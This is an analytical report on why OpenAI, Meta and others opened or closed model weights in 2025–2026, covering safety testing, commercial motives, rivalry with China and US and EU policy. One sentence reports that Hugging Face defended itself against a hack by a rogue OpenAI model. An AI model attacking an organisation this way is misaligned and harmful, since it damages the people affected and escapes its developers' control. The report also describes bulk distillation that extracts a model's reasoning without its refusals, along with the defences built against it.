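OpenAI and Meta both cited safety as a reason for their decisions about weights, but they also had products to sell and Chinese rivals giving away strong models. Commercial interest explains more of their decisions than safety findings or rivalry with China. Safety findings probably limited what they would publish, and rivalry may have affected when they acted. The evidence for this ranking is uneven because the three explanations often predict the same decision.

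### What each explanation predicts

If safety findings drove the decisions, we would expect a company to become more restrictive after finding a danger in its tests and less restrictive after reducing that danger. We would also expect it to withhold a dangerous model even if nobody would pay for it, and to be willing to publish a harmless one even if that reduced its sales.

If commercial interest drove the changes in position, a company would publish weights when it needs outside developers or has little to sell, and withhold them when customers would pay for the model. The models it opens would not compete with its own paid products.

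If rivalry with China drove the changes, American companies should release more open models soon after a Chinese developer releases a strong one, and those models should be good enough to replace it. But rivalry can also give companies a reason to keep their models closed. Goldman noted in April 2025 that OpenAI had justified doing so partly by saying that Chinese firms would use its technology to improve their own. Because rivalry could lead companies either to open or to close their models, it is hard to test as an explanation, so the details of what a company released are better evidence than whether it mentioned China.

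### DeepSeek R1 and the reaction to it

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before it answers. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, only 130 days earlier. A newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* described R1 as rivalling OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

A week later, on 27 January, Nvidia's share price plummeted as investors reacted to DeepSeek's claim that it had needed far fewer Nvidia chips than its American rivals. Daniel Newman, an analyst at the Futurum Group, told Goldman he doubted that companies which had ordered billions of dollars' worth of chips would now need only a few hundred.

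Others in the industry were more worried about prices. William Falcon, chief executive of the software company Lightning AI, thought companies might stop using OpenAI at scale if cheap open models proved good enough. The analyst Patrick Moorhead said that the closed developers had "momentary advantages" but no lasting protection from competitors. Meta had spent two years promoting free models, and now a Chinese start-up had a better one. "This was theirs to lose," the AI consultant Reuven Cohen said of Meta, which reportedly set up four "war rooms" of engineers to respond.

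### How far open models trail closed ones

A company can charge extra for a closed model only until a free model does the job as well, so how long that takes affects what the company gives up by publishing weights. Researchers have measured this delay in several ways.

Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single index. In October 2025 it compared the best open and closed scores since 2023 and measured how long open models had taken to reach each level. In May 2026 it took the best open model on each day of the year so far and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Both methods count a statistical tie as catching up. If the open model had to score strictly higher, the 2026 estimate of the lag would rise from four months to six.

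Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each major open model, he counted the days between the public first being able to use a closed model with at least the same score and the release of the open model's weights. R1 was 130 days behind, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. The lag then grows by a day each day until a better open model appears, so by 3 December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro, still the best open model, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, released two days earlier, was 177 days behind.

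*How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, measured how long open models took to reach scores that closed models had already reached on 17 benchmarks. The gap was almost twice as long on benchmarks with private questions as on those with public ones. This suggests that developers of open models train them, deliberately or not, to do well on public tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of the tasks that models can complete. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared only hacking ability.

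| Measure | Period or date | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | Jan 2023 – Oct 2025 | About 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, general index | Jan – May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models*, public benchmarks | 2026 | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, private benchmarks | 2026 | 8–10 months |
| Mozilla, task length | Sep 2026 | About 4.4 months |
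| Barry, hacking | Oct 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, best open model | 3 Dec 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka, best American open model | 3 Dec 2026 | 177 days |

It is unclear whether the gap has grown since R1. According to the LessWrong post, the gap was smallest around R1's release and had widened since, but the post appears to predate Kimi K3. By Raschka's measure, both of Moonshot's later models were closer to the frontier on release than R1 had been. Epoch AI's two averages differ by less than the first one's margin of error, about two months either way. All of these measures leave out unreleased closed models, so they may understate the gap.

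Still, every estimate is in months, so a company that publishes a model half a year after it goes on sale is giving away something that customers can probably get free elsewhere now or soon.

### Developers move from Llama to Qwen

American companies also lost many of the people who build on open models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face. Total downloads of Chinese models passed those of American ones in late July 2025. Alibaba's Qwen passed Meta's Llama in September, and by March 2026 it had 942 million downloads to Llama's 476 million. The models developers chose to modify changed even more. Meta's models were the base for 44% of newly published adaptations in August 2024, but by February 2026 Meta's share was 11% and Qwen's was 69%.

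Lambert and Brand also used data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. Meta's share of open-model traffic fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero a year later. The data cover only the ten most-used open models each month, so zero means none of Meta's models was among them.

Download counts only roughly measure how much a model is used. Automated software may download the same small model thousands of times, while a company may download a large one once and serve it to millions of people. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) tried to correct for this by counting at most one download per user per day. Of the downloads of models created in the year to August 2025, 17.1% were of Chinese models and 15.8% of American ones. That lead is much narrower, though models from individuals and international groups, which were counted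 separately, accounted for more than half of the downloads. The researchers also distrusted OpenRouter's figures because the service has a limited range of users.

Alibaba told reporters in August 2026 that people had downloaded its models more than 3 billion times in six months, according to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026). Hugging Face counted 418 million downloads for Google and 227 million for Meta in 2026. Alibaba's figure is the largest, but it is the hardest to compare with the others because it comes from the company itself.

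Researchers' choices are better evidence of real use, at least in science. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that among papers using a single family of models, 22% used Qwen, 1.9% used Google's Gemma and 0.7% used gpt-oss.

These figures undermined Zuckerberg's commercial reason for releasing Llama openly, which was that outside developers would make it cheaper to run. By late 2025, many of those developers were working on Qwen instead.

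### Meta after Llama 4

Meta's models had also fallen behind competitors' models. In mid-2024, its largest Llama 3.1 model matched the best closed model on Epoch AI's index. Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, scored lower than an open model that DeepSeek had updated 12 days earlier. Critics also alleged that Meta had trained Llama 4 on benchmark answers, according to *Life After Llama*.

Meta responded to competition by spending heavily on AI. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for a 49% nonvoting stake in Scale AI, valuing the company at $29 billion, according to MediaPost's *Meta Hybrid Superintelligence Could Shift To Mostly Closed AI Models*. Alexandr Wang left Scale to lead Meta's new superintelligence lab, and Meta offered some recruits pay worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Spending this much made it more important for Meta to earn money from its models, but it doesn't prove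 that Meta closed them for that reason.

Most of what outsiders know about the internal debate comes from unnamed sources. On 14 July 2025 the New York Times reported that Wang and other senior members of the lab had discussed abandoning Behemoth and developing a closed model instead. The newspaper, as quoted by Siegler, cited two people with knowledge of the matter. Its sources also said that Meta had finished training Behemoth but delayed its release because of poor internal results, and that testing had stopped when the new lab began work.

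Meta did not confirm any of this. A spokesperson said its position on open-source AI was "unchanged" and that it planned to keep releasing leading open models, according to BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness*. The report and the denial could both be true, because Zuckerberg had not approved any change. He published his superintelligence letter sixteen days later.

In December, Bloomberg's *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Meta might launch a model code-named Avocado as a closed product and sell access to it. According to The Decoder's *Meta is reportedly ditching open Llama models for Avocado*, support for openness inside Meta had weakened after Llama 4's poor performance. On 6 April 2026, two days before Meta launched Muse Spark, sources told Axios that the company would open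 some versions of its new models but that Wang had indicated some of the largest would stay proprietary.

Meta's later releases matched these reports, which makes the sources more believable about what Meta intended. The reports are weaker evidence of Meta's reasons, because the people who talked to reporters may have known about only part of the discussion or wanted to influence it.

### Testing the explanations against OpenAI

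Altman expressed his regret on Reddit 11 days after DeepSeek released R1. Rivalry with China and commercial interest could each explain this timing, because DeepSeek was both a Chinese developer and a cheap competitor. The timing would have looked the same if a French start-up had released R1.

OpenAI's choice of model is more informative. In April 2025, Goldman wrote that OpenAI couldn't release an open model that competed with its paid ones, and Naveen Rao of Databricks predicted it would release one that was big but not too big. Four months later, OpenAI released gpt-oss, just before the stronger, hosted GPT-5. Epoch AI later scored gpt-oss at 141 and GPT-5 at 150. The prediction was right, which is better evidence than an explanation found afterwards.

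OpenAI also had a commercial reason to publish weights. Its hosted models were no use to banks that keep customer data on their own computers, or to factories that need AI in machines without an internet connection. Rao thought this demand mattered more than DeepSeek.

Rivalry with China explains the release of gpt-oss less well. On Epoch AI's index, gpt-oss scored below the Qwen3 model whose weights Alibaba had released in July 2025, though the margins of error overlap. OpenAI then went at least fifteen months without releasing a successor. If its main aim had been to win developers back from Chinese models, it would probably have released a stronger model or kept releasing new ones. Lambert and Brand did find that the larger gpt-oss model was unusually popular for its size, so the release had some effect.

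OpenAI's safety findings allowed it to release an open-weight model, but they don't explain why it wanted to. They may explain why it didn't release the weights of a model closer to GPT-5, which it treated as High capability in biology. OpenAI also wanted to sell GPT-5, though, so either safety or commercial interest could explain why it kept that model closed.

### Testing them against Meta

The commercial explanation also fits the start of Meta's retreat. If the New York Times' sources were right, the lab was already discussing a closed model in July 2025, when Meta's most visible problem was weak models. Meta has not published a finding from that period that Behemoth was dangerous. The biological risks that Wang later cited came from Muse Spark, a different model, so they can't have started the discussion. They could still have decided its outcome, since a high risk rating in April 2026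 would have been a good reason to withhold the weights even if Meta had wanted to publish them.

Meta did not offer general paid access to Muse Spark until July 2026, three months after launch. This delay counts against the simple explanation that Meta closed the model in order to sell it. Meta may have wanted to keep the model exclusive to its own assistant, or it may not have been ready to sell access.

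Rivalry with China should have pushed Meta to publish more during this period, unless its main worry was that Chinese developers would copy its work. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in the same month as Zuckerberg's letter, but Meta responded by publishing less.

Rivalry seems to explain the reopening better. Zuckerberg announced it on 10 August 2026, 25 days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, and argued that American open models should be the best in the world. But he had already said in April that the Muse family would include open models, so Kimi K3 can't have prompted the plan. Its launch may have led Meta to act sooner or to open a larger model. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, suggested that Meta also had commercial motives, since its recent models had fallen short of its rivals' and openness would set it apart and help reassure investors.

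Meta promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 more than two months before it announced that an open version had passed its safety rules. This order suggests that safety testing was a condition of the release rather than the reason for it. Meta could have done much of the testing before the promise, though, and it hasn't said when it concluded that the open version passed.

### Where the explanations cannot be separated

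A company's most capable model is usually both its most dangerous and the one customers will pay most for. A company that cares only about safety and a company that cares only about profit would therefore both keep that model closed and release the weights of a weaker one. Both would also be more willing to release an older model, because doing so adds less danger and loses fewer sales. The pattern and timing of releases in 2025 and 2026 therefore cannot show which motive mattered more.

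Only unusual cases can separate competitive motives from safety motives. If reports of Behemoth's poor results are accurate, Meta withheld a model that seems to have been disappointing rather than dangerous, which suggests a competitive motive. Moonshot's removal of hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests a safety motive, because it made the model worse at something customers might want, for a stated safety reason. Pressure from the Chinese government could also explain the removal.

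Alibaba is a useful comparison because, as a Chinese company, it doesn't need to catch up with China. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes how China's open models attract users, whose work improves the models and attracts more users. Alibaba also offers Qwen to businesses through its cloud service, so free models can bring in paying customers. Yet it withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max in November 2026, when it believed the model could rival the best American ones. Meta and OpenAI did much the same, which suggests that a company doesn't need a Chinese rival to open its weaker models and sell its best.

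There is another problem with using rivalry with China to explain the positions of American companies in general. On 3 December 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on the index that Raschka used, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, scored 337. Anthropic could have given the United States the lead in open models that day by releasing the weights of Fable 5.2, which it was already selling. Its reason for not doing so, whether safety or revenue, mattered more to the company than beating China at open weights.

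## What companies asked of governments and what governments did

American companies often cited rivalry with China when they wanted something from Washington, though it may not explain what they released. In March 2025 OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic cited DeepSeek in support of different policies. The US government then encouraged open weights without requiring anything of the companies that publish them. The European Union imposed duties on developers of the most powerful models, whether open or closed. By late 2026 the debate in Washington had shifted to Chinese models and how their developers had made them.

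### Four submissions on the US Action Plan

In February 2025, weeks after DeepSeek released R1, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for advice on an AI Action Plan, a statement of federal policy. OpenAI (2025), Anthropic (2025) and Google (*Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology*, 2025) published their submissions. Meta gave its submission to a journalist, who quoted it in Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*.

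| Company | Open models | Chinese models | Export controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Open or closed is "a false choice", and America needs both | Allied countries' data centres could ban those that threaten privacy and security | Controls on weights, "if any", should protect American technology but help American models spread |
| Meta | "Essential for the U.S. to win the AI race against China" | DeepSeek and others would set the world's standard if Washington restricted American open models | None on open models |
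| Anthropic | The government should be able to test powerful models quickly, including those published online | The same tests as for American models | Tighter on chips, and "appropriate" restrictions on "certain model weights" |
| Google | No request | Not mentioned | "Balanced", with lighter burdens on American cloud companies |

Meta and Anthropic may have had different weights in mind when they took seemingly contradictory positions on export controls. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the Diffusion Rule, which limited exports of advanced chips and of the weights of the most powerful closed models, but exempted published weights. Anthropic did not ask the government to end that exemption. It was mainly concerned that a foreign power might steal weights that a company was trying to keep private. Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), published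 in April, supported the rule and concentrated on chips. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May.

Meta still had reason to worry. In 2024 members of Congress had proposed the ENFORCE Act, which could have effectively prohibited American developers from releasing open weights, according to Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race*. Support for the bill grew that November, after Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had used a Llama model. Platformer pointed out that Meta did not mention this in its submission.

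OpenAI's case against DeepSeek mixed up the company's app with its downloadable weights. OpenAI called DeepSeek "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available" and warned that Chinese law could force it to hand over users' data. That is a good reason to avoid the app, which sends data to DeepSeek, but not the weights, which a business can run on its own servers without sending DeepSeek anything. OpenAI also warned that the Chinese government could make DeepSeek manipulate its models to cause harm. That risk does apply to the weights, since the download would include any hidden fault.

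Anthropic reported that R1 had answered most of the company's questions about biological weapons, even when the malicious purpose was obvious, but had no capabilities that directly threatened national security. It cited R1 in arguing that the government should have the staff and computers to test later models.

Google published the weights of Gemma 3 in the same month, but none of its requests mentioned open models by name. One would have helped Gemma anyway. "Nor should developers bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users," Google wrote. Liability for what other people did with a model was the feature of SB 1047 that had most worried developers of open weights. Google's proposed rule would most benefit companies that cannot see or stop the misuse.

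### How the requests compare with the companies' conduct

OpenAI's request on open models was consistent with its later actions. Altman announced an open-weight model 18 days after the date on the submission, and the company released it that summer. OpenAI's position on Chinese models is less clear. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported on 22 July 2026 that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Within days, OpenAI had signed the industry letter against restrictions. An OpenAI spokesperson had told Axios that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" but was a reason for a national framework to evaluate new models.

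The letter, published as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), does not mention China. It asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", so signatories can still support restrictions they consider timely. OpenAI could therefore sign it without withdrawing its 2025 suggestion about Chinese models in allied data centres. According to Forlini's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters the day before the letter's date that "having more models is a good thing", but he did not directly oppose a ban.

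Meta had the greatest mismatch between what it told the government and what it said and did elsewhere. Six weeks before the submissions were due, it published a safety framework with conditions for withholding a model. It then told the government that open models were essential to American dominance. According to Platformer, whose author has a partner at Anthropic, Meta's submission did not contain the word "safety". Four months later, Zuckerberg told the public that superintelligence would raise novel safety concerns. In April 2026 Meta closed its flagship model, and it stopped releasing open models for a time, though no American law required it to.

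Meta's safety concerns may have been sincere despite the omission. A company has little reason to volunteer a danger to officials who might regulate it, and this administration had made clear that it disliked talk of AI safety. A submission is therefore a poor guide to what a company believes about risk, and a better guide to which rules it expects to cost it money.

Anthropic's requests match its conduct and what Amodei said later. They also suited its business, because tighter chip controls would hold back Chinese competitors. But one request would have burdened Anthropic itself. It wrote that if evidence showed that AI posed critical risks to national security, "developers like Anthropic should be required to test their systems". That request is better evidence of sincerity than the ones that served its interests, though a large company can afford compulsory testing more easily than a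 start-up that publishes weights.

OpenAI and Anthropic had similar proposals for federal regulation in July 2026 but endorsed different versions of a Massachusetts bill on frontier safety. The version Anthropic endorsed required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports, and allowed the state attorney general to sue. The version OpenAI endorsed had none of these provisions, Axios reported.

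### What the Action Plan did for open weights

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published on 23 July 2025, has a section on encouraging open-source and open-weight AI. It describes open models as valuable to start-ups that do not want to depend on one supplier, to organisations with data too sensitive to send out, and to academic research. It also argues that open models have geopolitical value because they could become the standard in business and research worldwide. Meta had made the same argument eight months earlier in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024).

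The plan let developers choose between open and closed release and did not require them to test models first. Under the plan, federal agencies were to make it easier for researchers and start-ups to get computing power, and to help small businesses adopt open models. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, was to evaluate frontier models for national security risks and study Chinese models for censorship and propaganda.

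Meta avoided the controls it had feared, and Anthropic got some of the government testing it wanted. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed the testing and said strict export controls and transparency standards were still needed.

The White House plan probably changed few decisions about releases. OpenAI published gpt-oss 13 days later, but had announced it in March. Zuckerberg's letter about being careful with open source came one week after the White House had called for more of it, so pressure from the US government did not cause Meta's greater caution that summer.

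### The EU exemption and where it stops

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a policy for obeying copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two requirements because anyone can examine a published model, so the documents would add less. They must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a data summary, because weights do not reveal what a model was trained on.

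To qualify for the open-source exemption in the EU's AI Act, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its design and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model freely. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude licences with limits based on the number of users. Llama 4's licence does not qualify because it has a limit of 700 million monthly users, but the Apache 2.0 licence of gpt-oss does.

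Constantin notes that the exemption also ends when a model carries "systemic risk", as a frontier model is likely to. The law presumes such a risk if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, though the developer can contest this. The developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, including by simulated attack, reduce any risks found, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties address danger to the public, which publishing the model does not reduce. According to the Act's preamble, safety measures may be harder to carry out after an open release.

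A rough calculation shows how this might affect Muse Spark Open. A common rule of thumb puts the operations needed for training at six for every active weight and every token of text. With 42 billion active weights, the model would reach the EU threshold at

10<sup>25</sup> ÷ (6 × 42 × 10<sup>9</sup>) ≈ 40 × 10<sup>12</sup>,

or about 40 trillion tokens. Meta reported training Llama 4 Scout on about that many in 2025, and later stages of training add to the total. Muse Spark Open is therefore probably near the threshold or above it, and opening the weights would bring Meta little or no relief.

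In July 2025 the EU also published a voluntary code of practice, which gives companies a recognised way to show they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to sign it, but Meta refused. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Kaplan's complaint was about rules for frontier models in general, so Meta's refusal to sign was not specifically a defence of open models. Meta still had to comply with the law and demonstrate its compliance in some other way. The Act also does not explain why Meta made Muse Spark a closed model the following April, because open and closed models with systemic risk have the same duties.

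### California's SB 53

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after vetoing SB 1047, and the new law is milder. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU threshold, and puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, report serious safety incidents to the state, and publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment when they release a new model. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

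SB 53 covers open weights but doesn't restrict them. It defines deploying a model as making it available to others to use, modify or copy, which includes publishing the weights. The framework must describe how the company protects its unreleased weights, which implies that the company may release others. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 doesn't forbid developers to release dangerous models or require them to be able to shut models down, so a developer of open weights can comply by honestly disclosing what it did.

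This makes the law much less restrictive for open models, but also a weaker check. If a company finds a serious risk in testing and publishes the weights anyway, the state could penalise it if the release broke its own framework. If the framework allowed the release, the company would have complied.

By the same rule of thumb, a model with 42 billion active weights would need about 400 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold. Reinforcement learning also counts, so Muse Spark Open could reach it with less text, but the model may well fall outside the law. If the law does apply, SB 53 requires the risk summary by release day, whereas Meta promised its full evaluation report "soon" after the October release. A detailed enough model card could meet that requirement.

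### The dispute over distillation

In August 2026, Zuckerberg made new requests of Washington. He wanted lower barriers for American open models, faster construction of power supplies and data centres, and for officials to reconsider their hostility to distillation, here meaning training one company's model on another's outputs. He defended the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe", as quoted in ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026), and argued that the United States could not lead if it restricted itself on distillation.

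The administration saw distillation by Chinese companies as theft. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in April 2026 that China was stealing from American laboratories on an "industrial scale". In July the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Anthropic had accused DeepSeek of distillation, and Amodei listed preventing it among the measures he considered more important than anything to do with open weights.

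Most people in this debate accept that some distillation is legitimate. Meta made Muse Glimmer by distilling its own larger model, and nobody objects to that. The industry letter defends the technique as widely used but says that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" raise real concerns. The dispute is over customers who pay for access to a closed model and use its answers to train a competitor, in violation of its terms of service.

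Zuckerberg's principle is appealing, and AI companies depend on something like it when they train on other people's writing. OpenAI made a similar case in its 2025 submission, asking for "the freedom to learn" from copyrighted work. It is awkward for a company to claim that freedom and then deny it to whoever learns from its own model. But Anthropic complained of more than observation. According to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, it reported in October that distillers were sending requests in bulk to draw out Claude's reasoning. Another objection is safety, since someone can copy a model's skills without copying its refusals.

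Anthropic has tried to stop distillation without a new law. It stopped users from editing conversation records, a trick that had helped them extract reasoning, and built a system to detect bulk copying. It also lowered suspects' usage limits, closed tens of thousands of accounts, and began charging for some malicious requests even when they produced nothing useful. The company estimated that distillers could extract 90 to 99% less reasoning text as a result.

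Anthropic said the detector's false-positive rate was below 0.1%. Because distillers are rare, even a rate that low could flag more honest customers than distillers. On a hypothetical service with a million accounts, 100 of them belonging to distillers, a rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about 1,000 honest customers, ten for every distiller. Anthropic acknowledged that its measures could disrupt legitimate users and cost it revenue.

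Each company's view of distillation suits its place in the market. Anthropic and OpenAI sell some of the most capable models, so they have the most to lose from copying. Meta has spent much of the past two years catching up and would benefit from a right to distil its rivals' models. It also gives up less, because anyone can already distil the models it publishes. SpaceX signed the letter defending distillation, although its subsidiary xAI forbids people from using Grok 2.5 to train other models. These interests don't make either side wrong, but they are a reason to judge the arguments without much regard to who is making them.

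The dispute matters for open weights because several of the best open models come from companies accused of distillation. Advocates told Axios that treating distillation as theft could lead to restrictions on all open models, including those from developers who had copied nobody. If Chinese models depend heavily on American ones, they should fall further behind during 2027 because of Anthropic's defences. If the gap stays the same, distillation explains less of their success than officials believed.

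### Proposed limits on Chinese models

US officials considered several ways to discourage the use of Chinese models. According to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List in 2025, which would have required Americans to get a licence to access their technology. After Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026, the administration reportedly discussed a ban and milder steps, such as security warnings and limits on government purchases. By mid-October it had listed none of the laboratories.

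Congress focused on the government's own use of Chinese models. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for 2027 would bar the Defense Department from using models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and other Chinese companies. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced in the House on 1 October, would extend a similar ban to all federal agencies and to software built on such models. Both were still proposals when Zhou described them two weeks later.

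The Senate provision also covers models "substantially derived" from a banned one, including by distillation. The version of Llama that DeepSeek published with R1 could therefore count as a Chinese derivative, even though it began as an American model. The provision would be hard to enforce, because a contractor may not know whose outputs were used to train the model it bought.

In November the administration was considering a lighter measure that would require companies using Chinese AI to disclose it on their websites. Officials had in mind companies such as Airbnb, whose customer service agent uses Alibaba's Qwen. Airbnb replied that it mostly uses American models and runs Chinese ones only through approved American providers. Reuters had found that the federal government was itself using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations on one of its websites.

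On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published a joint report that compared Chinese open models to Huawei's telephone equipment, which spread because it was cheap and worked, but later cost billions of dollars to remove. The comparison is useful on dependence but less so on cost, because a company that reaches Qwen through a hosting service can often switch to another model by changing some software, without replacing any physical equipment. The committees conceded that the United States "lacks a competitive open-weight alternative" at the price and performance customers want, and their first group of recommendations is about building one.

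There is also a security argument against a ban. According to Reuters, Hugging Face reported in July that it had used a Chinese open-weight model to defend itself against a hack by a rogue OpenAI model, because closed models restrict cybersecurity work. Hugging Face needed a model that no supplier could limit, and the best one available was Chinese. One incident is not enough to show whether open models help defenders more than attackers, and Amodei doubts that they do.

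### US access to models before release

The US government also began to intervene in the release of American models, mainly hosted ones. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. That month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes this as licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

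Two people told CNBC that officials then started deciding which companies could use the newest models first (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that the government approves releases.

It is unclear whether the framework covers open-weight models. The administration was still refusing to release information about it in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). A review before release would make at least as much sense for open weights as for a hosted model, since no one can change the outcome once the weights are published. The government's other methods don't work for open weights. It can ask OpenAI to admit a few trusted customers first, and it could make Anthropic take a model offline, but published weights have no customer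 list and no single service to shut down.

If officials decided that a model was safe only for selected users, its developer could still sell it through a hosted service but could not publish the weights. Such a system could keep the strongest American models closed even without a rule against open models. It could not stop Moonshot or DeepSeek, which can publish from China without U.S. approval. Meta had warned in March 2025 that export controls on open models would leave Chinese companies to set the standard, and the same objection would apply to a review that delayed only American releases.
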